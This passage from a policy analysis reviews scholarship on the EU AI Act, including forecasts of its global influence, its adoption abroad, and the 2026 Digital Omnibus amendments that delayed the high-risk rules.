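Almada and Radu's objection to measuring risk as probability times severity also applies to the adopted Act, because Article 3 defines risk as a combination of the two. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury rated 100 on some scale of severity, and a scoring system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor setback rated 1. Both have a risk of 0.1. This number is useful for the machine. But if a bank, a landlord, a phone company and an insurer all use such scoring systems, each would record a small risk, and none would record what happens to a person whom all four reject. It may also make no sense to put a number on some losses, such as being treated as a mere object.

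Almada and Radu also point out that providers have to turn abstract legal requirements into software. If a provider misunderstands what fairness requires, the mistake becomes part of the system, and large systems are slow to change.

The adopted text keeps the formula, but some of its wording weakens the objection. The preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time in connection with the bans on manipulation, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a "serious incident" even if nobody is injured.

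The SCHUFA case supports Almada and Radu's warning about countries that copy the Act. In Europe, the GDPR and an active court filled a gap in the AI Act. A country that copies only the AI Act would still have that gap. Many countries have data protection laws modelled on Europe's, but their courts would have to interpret them just as generously to fill it.

Pavlidis (2026) takes the opposing view in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*. He argues that fundamental rights in the Act work as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" throughout the life of an AI system, not just as aspirations. For example, the ban on social scoring is a threshold that no provider may cross, however useful the product, and a risk to rights triggers an impact assessment. Pavlidis thinks the Act could become a model for protecting rights, though he expects difficulties in implementing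 it.

The disagreement is largely about who applies these thresholds. For live facial recognition, a judge or an independent authority applies them, and Pavlidis's description fits well. For most high-risk systems, the provider decides whether the risk to rights is acceptable and the deployer assesses the consequences, and an authority may never review either judgment. Almada and Radu's criticism is more convincing for this much larger group.

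In *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Teo (2025) finds the role of dignity in the Act "unclear and inconsistent". The rules on human oversight, the part of the draft most closely connected with dignity, improved somewhat. Deployers must now assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the legislators did not restore the leaked version's protection for people who disregard a system's output.

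### Who has taken up the 2022 article

Few scholars appear to have cited Gstrein's 2022 article. The clearest citation is his own, in the 2024 paper, which uses the article mostly for the history of the draft and the EU's hopes for a Brussels effect. Pavlidis writes about the same tension between market law and rights but does not cite it. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, an article in the journal that published the 2024 paper, lists Siegmann and Anderljung, Engler, and Bradford as authors who have speculated about the AI Act's global influence, but not Gstrein.

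The 2024 paper has received more attention. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) builds on it and responds to it in analysing how responsibility should be divided when several companies contribute to one AI system. The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* summarised the 2024 paper's concerns about enforcement and unelected "technocrats". It also wrongly credits the three authors with dividing AI risks into three groups, a division they took from a report by Maham and Küspert.

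Later criticism of the Act that resembles Gstrein's is poor evidence of his influence, because Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had made many of the same points a year before him. Other scholars could have taken those points from their work, as Gstrein did.

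## Whether the AI Act became a global standard

In 2022 Gstrein expected the AI Act to be a starting point for AI rules around the world, but to have less influence than the GDPR. Two other forecasts from that year were more specific about which parts of the Act would spread, and how.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2024

Siegmann and Anderljung were the most confident. They expected companies, especially large American technology companies, to apply some of the rules on high-risk systems outside Europe as well. They thought this was particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets tend to be regional. They also expected some countries to pass similar laws, particularly the EU's major trading partners, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United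 States.

Alex Engler's commentary for Brookings predicted a limited Brussels effect. Manufacturers of regulated goods would probably adapt all their production to the Act, because separate production lines are expensive. But foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards through international bodies closely tied to the European standards organisations. The EU would therefore require that rules exist but would not set them alone.

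For AI in services, Engler thought the spread of the EU rules beyond Europe would depend on how connected a system was. LinkedIn's job recommendations use one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would probably reach everyone. A developer that builds separate hiring models for each employer and language could follow the EU rules only in Europe. Engler also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is easy.

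The two forecasts also define the Brussels effect differently. If a country copies the Act simply because it likes the law, Siegmann and Anderljung count this as a de jure Brussels effect. Engler treats it as inspiration, because he reserves the term "Brussels effect" for cases where the EU sets the rules unilaterally through the pull of its market.

By August 2024, Gstrein and colleagues were a little more hopeful than Gstrein had been when writing alone. They wrote that the Act "seems bound to become a global benchmark", but they also gave reasons for doubt. The principles of data protection were well established before work on the GDPR began, through laws dating back to the 1970s and a 1995 EU directive, whereas AI was still changing quickly. Europe also had less influence over AI than the United States or China. They cited a European Court of Auditors finding that EU investment in AI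 was not keeping pace with that of its global competitors.

### What companies have done

Nobody can yet test the forecasts about high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the rules for them in 2026. The rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2028. Manufacturers may already be preparing, but they do not yet have a legal duty in the EU that they could choose to follow for customers abroad as well.

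The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so they offer better evidence. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A developer usually tests a model once and then sells it everywhere, so tests done to meet the EU rules also cover the model that customers in Brazil or Japan use. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before these rules applied, so it is hard to say how much of their testing is due to the EU.

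Companies can also separate Europe from the rest of the market for a large model with a clause in the licence, without training a second version. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images. Meta's complaints were about European regulation in general, including data protection, so the exclusion is only weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act itself.

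Engler's forecast about chatbots can be checked against only four months of evidence, because the duty to disclose them began to apply in August 2026. Even if notices are now common, the AI Act may not be the cause, as California has required some commercial and political bots to identify themselves since 2019. The evidence on company behaviour therefore neither establishes nor rules out a strong Brussels effect.

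### What other countries took from the Act

South Korea is the best example in support of the prediction that other countries would copy the EU. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, South Korea puts special duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and loans, and requires companies to label AI-generated content. It did not adopt the EU's bans. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

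This is close to what Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for a major trading partner. It also weakens Gstrein's claim that only the EU had the will and ability to regulate AI comprehensively. South Korea's duties for sensitive uses took effect almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties will.

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 sorts AI by risk, bans some uses, including social scoring, and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. It also gives people rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it. In the EU, some of these rights are in the GDPR rather than the AI Act, so the bill combines the two European laws more directly than the EU did. The bill still needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies.

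In the United States, the EU's influence is clearest at state level. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that is mainly about discrimination but, like the AI Act, uses the term "high-risk" and divides duties between developers and deployers. The legislature postponed its start date in 2025. California's law of September 2025 on the most advanced models partly overlaps with the EU's rules on systemic risk. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

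The federal government has moved the other way. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU, and so far it has not.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted on 17 May 2024, took less from the EU than one might expect, given that the Commission negotiated on the EU's behalf. The treaty requires governments to reduce risks in proportion to their severity, much as the AI Act does. But it consists mostly of general principles, such as respect for human dignity and individual autonomy, and has no list of banned uses. It binds public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector.

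The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, but it needs five ratifications to take effect. The convention resembles the value-based strategy that Gstrein and Zwitter recommended in 2021. It also shares a weakness they had accepted in Convention 108+, which is that countries agree on principles more easily than on duties for companies.

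Gstrein's modest forecast fits this record well. Legislators in several places started from the EU's ideas and then dropped the parts they did not want. The AI Act still has far less influence than the GDPR, but Gstrein and colleagues were right that the comparison is uneven. Little of this counts as a Brussels effect by Engler's stricter standard, because there is no sign that exporters forced South Korea or Colorado to act.

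### Mutual learning among regulators

Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong way to look at the AI Act. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, he uses Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. It describes regulators who face the same problem, do not know which rules work best, and have no central authority above them. They try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Their laws may become more alike, or stay different where conditions differ.

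One of Crum's two main reasons why AI fits this theory is the market. A software company can often replace one AI model with another without much trouble, whereas users of a social network depend on everyone else being there. Crum therefore expects more suppliers and more products made for particular countries.

The other reason is the Act itself, which mostly sets procedures and leaves the standards for later. It also uses different strategies for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Crum doubts that other countries will copy all of such an unsettled design, though they may copy the bans. He cites Gstrein's 2022 article for the view that the EU limited its chances of setting a "gold standard" by moving so early.

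The selective copying by South Korea and Brazil fits Crum's account. His argument about the market is less certain. He thinks companies can easily sell different versions of AI built into cars or medical devices. Engler expected manufacturers to use one process for everyone, and Siegmann and Anderljung listed medical devices among the most likely cases of a Brussels effect. Both views could be partly right, because a factory can build identical machines and load different software onto them. The effect of the product rules can't be tested until after August 2028.

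Mutual learning also requires willing partners. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, all EU member states and China supported a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Crum treats the statement as a sign of broad agreement on the main concerns, which is generous given that the country with the strongest AI companies did not sign it.

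Crum expects some EU policymakers to find it hard to give up the hope of leading the world. The European Commission still says on its *AI Act* web page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". By late 2025, however, the Commission was asking for changes within the EU.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend and delay parts of the AI Act. The high-risk rules would start only once standards and other support were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Providers would no longer have to register systems they had exempted from those rules. The proposal would also loosen the conditions for using sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find bias.

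Parliament and the member states' governments soon agreed to fixed dates for the delay, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reported that the talks failed on 28 April 2026, after 12 hours, over whether the Act should exempt AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Without a deal, the rules for hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026.

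The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after nine more hours of talks. Reuters reported in *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) that critics saw the deal as Europe giving in to Big Tech. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July.

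| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

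Some systems can remain exempt from the high-risk rules after the delay ends. For example, a company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. A job applicant in 2029 could therefore face a system that nobody has had to check under the Act.

The negotiators compromised on products. The final text exempts machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission may waive individual AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people equally well. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience does not count as one.

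Parliament and the governments rejected some of the Commission's cuts. Providers must still register exempted systems, though with less information. Many more organisations, including those that merely use an AI system, may now use sensitive data to look for bias, but only where strictly necessary. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

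The new bans are the clearest gain for dignity. The legislators justify them by citing the harm that "nudification" apps do to victims' human dignity and other rights. A provider may not sell a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as adding filters or training the model to refuse. An organisation also breaks the ban if it deliberately uses a system for this purpose, even if the system is legal.

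The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The AI Office will also supervise AI in very large online platforms. This should make national authorities less likely to disagree about the same chatbot, one of the problems Gstrein and colleagues expected based on experience with the GDPR.

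### "A Story without a Plot?"

Gstrein responded to the Commission's proposal in March 2026, while negotiations were still going on. His essay *The EU AI Act: A Story without a Plot?* argues that the EU has lost its way in regulating AI. He tells the story in chapters, beginning with a "grande ambition" in 2021, when the Commission promised Europeans AI that was safe, transparent and centred on people. They might not get the newest systems first, but they would get mature ones.

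Gstrein recalls early doubts about whether the Act was meant to protect rights and dignity, but he now judges the result less harshly than his 2022 article suggested he would. He thinks the hybrid law could have been an acceptable, pragmatic compromise, because the EU is good at regulating markets and many high-risk systems are part of products that already have standards. Using familiar methods could also be a way to treat AI like any other technology.

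In Gstrein's account, global tensions, worried businesses and overburdened authorities then ended the ambition. His chapter on the Omnibus is called "Death by a Thousand paper cuts". He accepts that removing pure paperwork saves companies money, but he denies that weaker safeguards lead directly to more innovation. He thinks Europe lacks the investment and infrastructure to put AI to use.

Gstrein worries most about the Commission's piecemeal method. The Commission started from a political message that there should be less regulation, collected complaints from companies and other stakeholders in workshops, and turned them into technical amendments to a law that did not yet fully apply. Gstrein writes that even scholars who have studied the field for years find the amendments hard to interpret. Nobody could say what the Act was for anymore, and businesses, civil society and governments were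 all unhappy. He asked Parliament and the governments to restore a political purpose based on democratic representation and constitutional principles.

Gstrein considers the usual question of whether regulation helps or hinders innovation too narrow. He argues that AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say in how it develops. A general law, made by elected legislators before the technology had settled, was supposed to give them that say. In his view, the EU's hesitation handed the initiative back to those who "move fast and break things" and allowed China and the United States to shape the rules.

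### The case for the delay

The Commission's main reasons, which the legislators repeat in the law's preamble, are practical. The technical standards were not ready, and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first official standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

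This is a good argument for a delay. Gstrein mentions the late standards, but he doesn't say what the EU should have done about them by August. The legislators' further claim that the changes do not reduce protection is harder to accept, because people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait sixteen months longer for safeguards the EU had promised them, and longer still if the system was on sale before the new date.

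Gstrein's complaint that the Act lacks a vision holds up better, though the final law differs somewhat from the version he criticised. Parliament and the governments restored safeguards and added bans that concretely protect dignity. But these bans respond to one scandalous use of AI, and most of the other changes are the technical repairs he described.

The reactions also fit his account. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider programme of digital deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism to Gstrein's, that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU only bought time. However, unhappiness on all sides is weak evidence of a missing purpose,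 because an ordinary compromise can also leave every side unhappy.

Gstrein was too pessimistic about the timing. He wrote that it would be a "legislative miracle" if the Omnibus passed "in a couple of weeks", and advised companies and public authorities to prepare for the August deadline. Parliament and the governments needed about three more months. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the law on 24 July and it took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline. Gstrein's advice was still sensible, because nobody could count on a delay after the talks failed in April.

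His claim about the United States and China is the hardest to support. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement nine months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Crum also reports that American pressure, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. So at least some of the influence went from the United States to the EU. The delay probably matters more to countries that have not yet chosen a regulatory model, because they can copy the text of the EU's high-risk rules but cannot see how those rules work in practice until December 2027.
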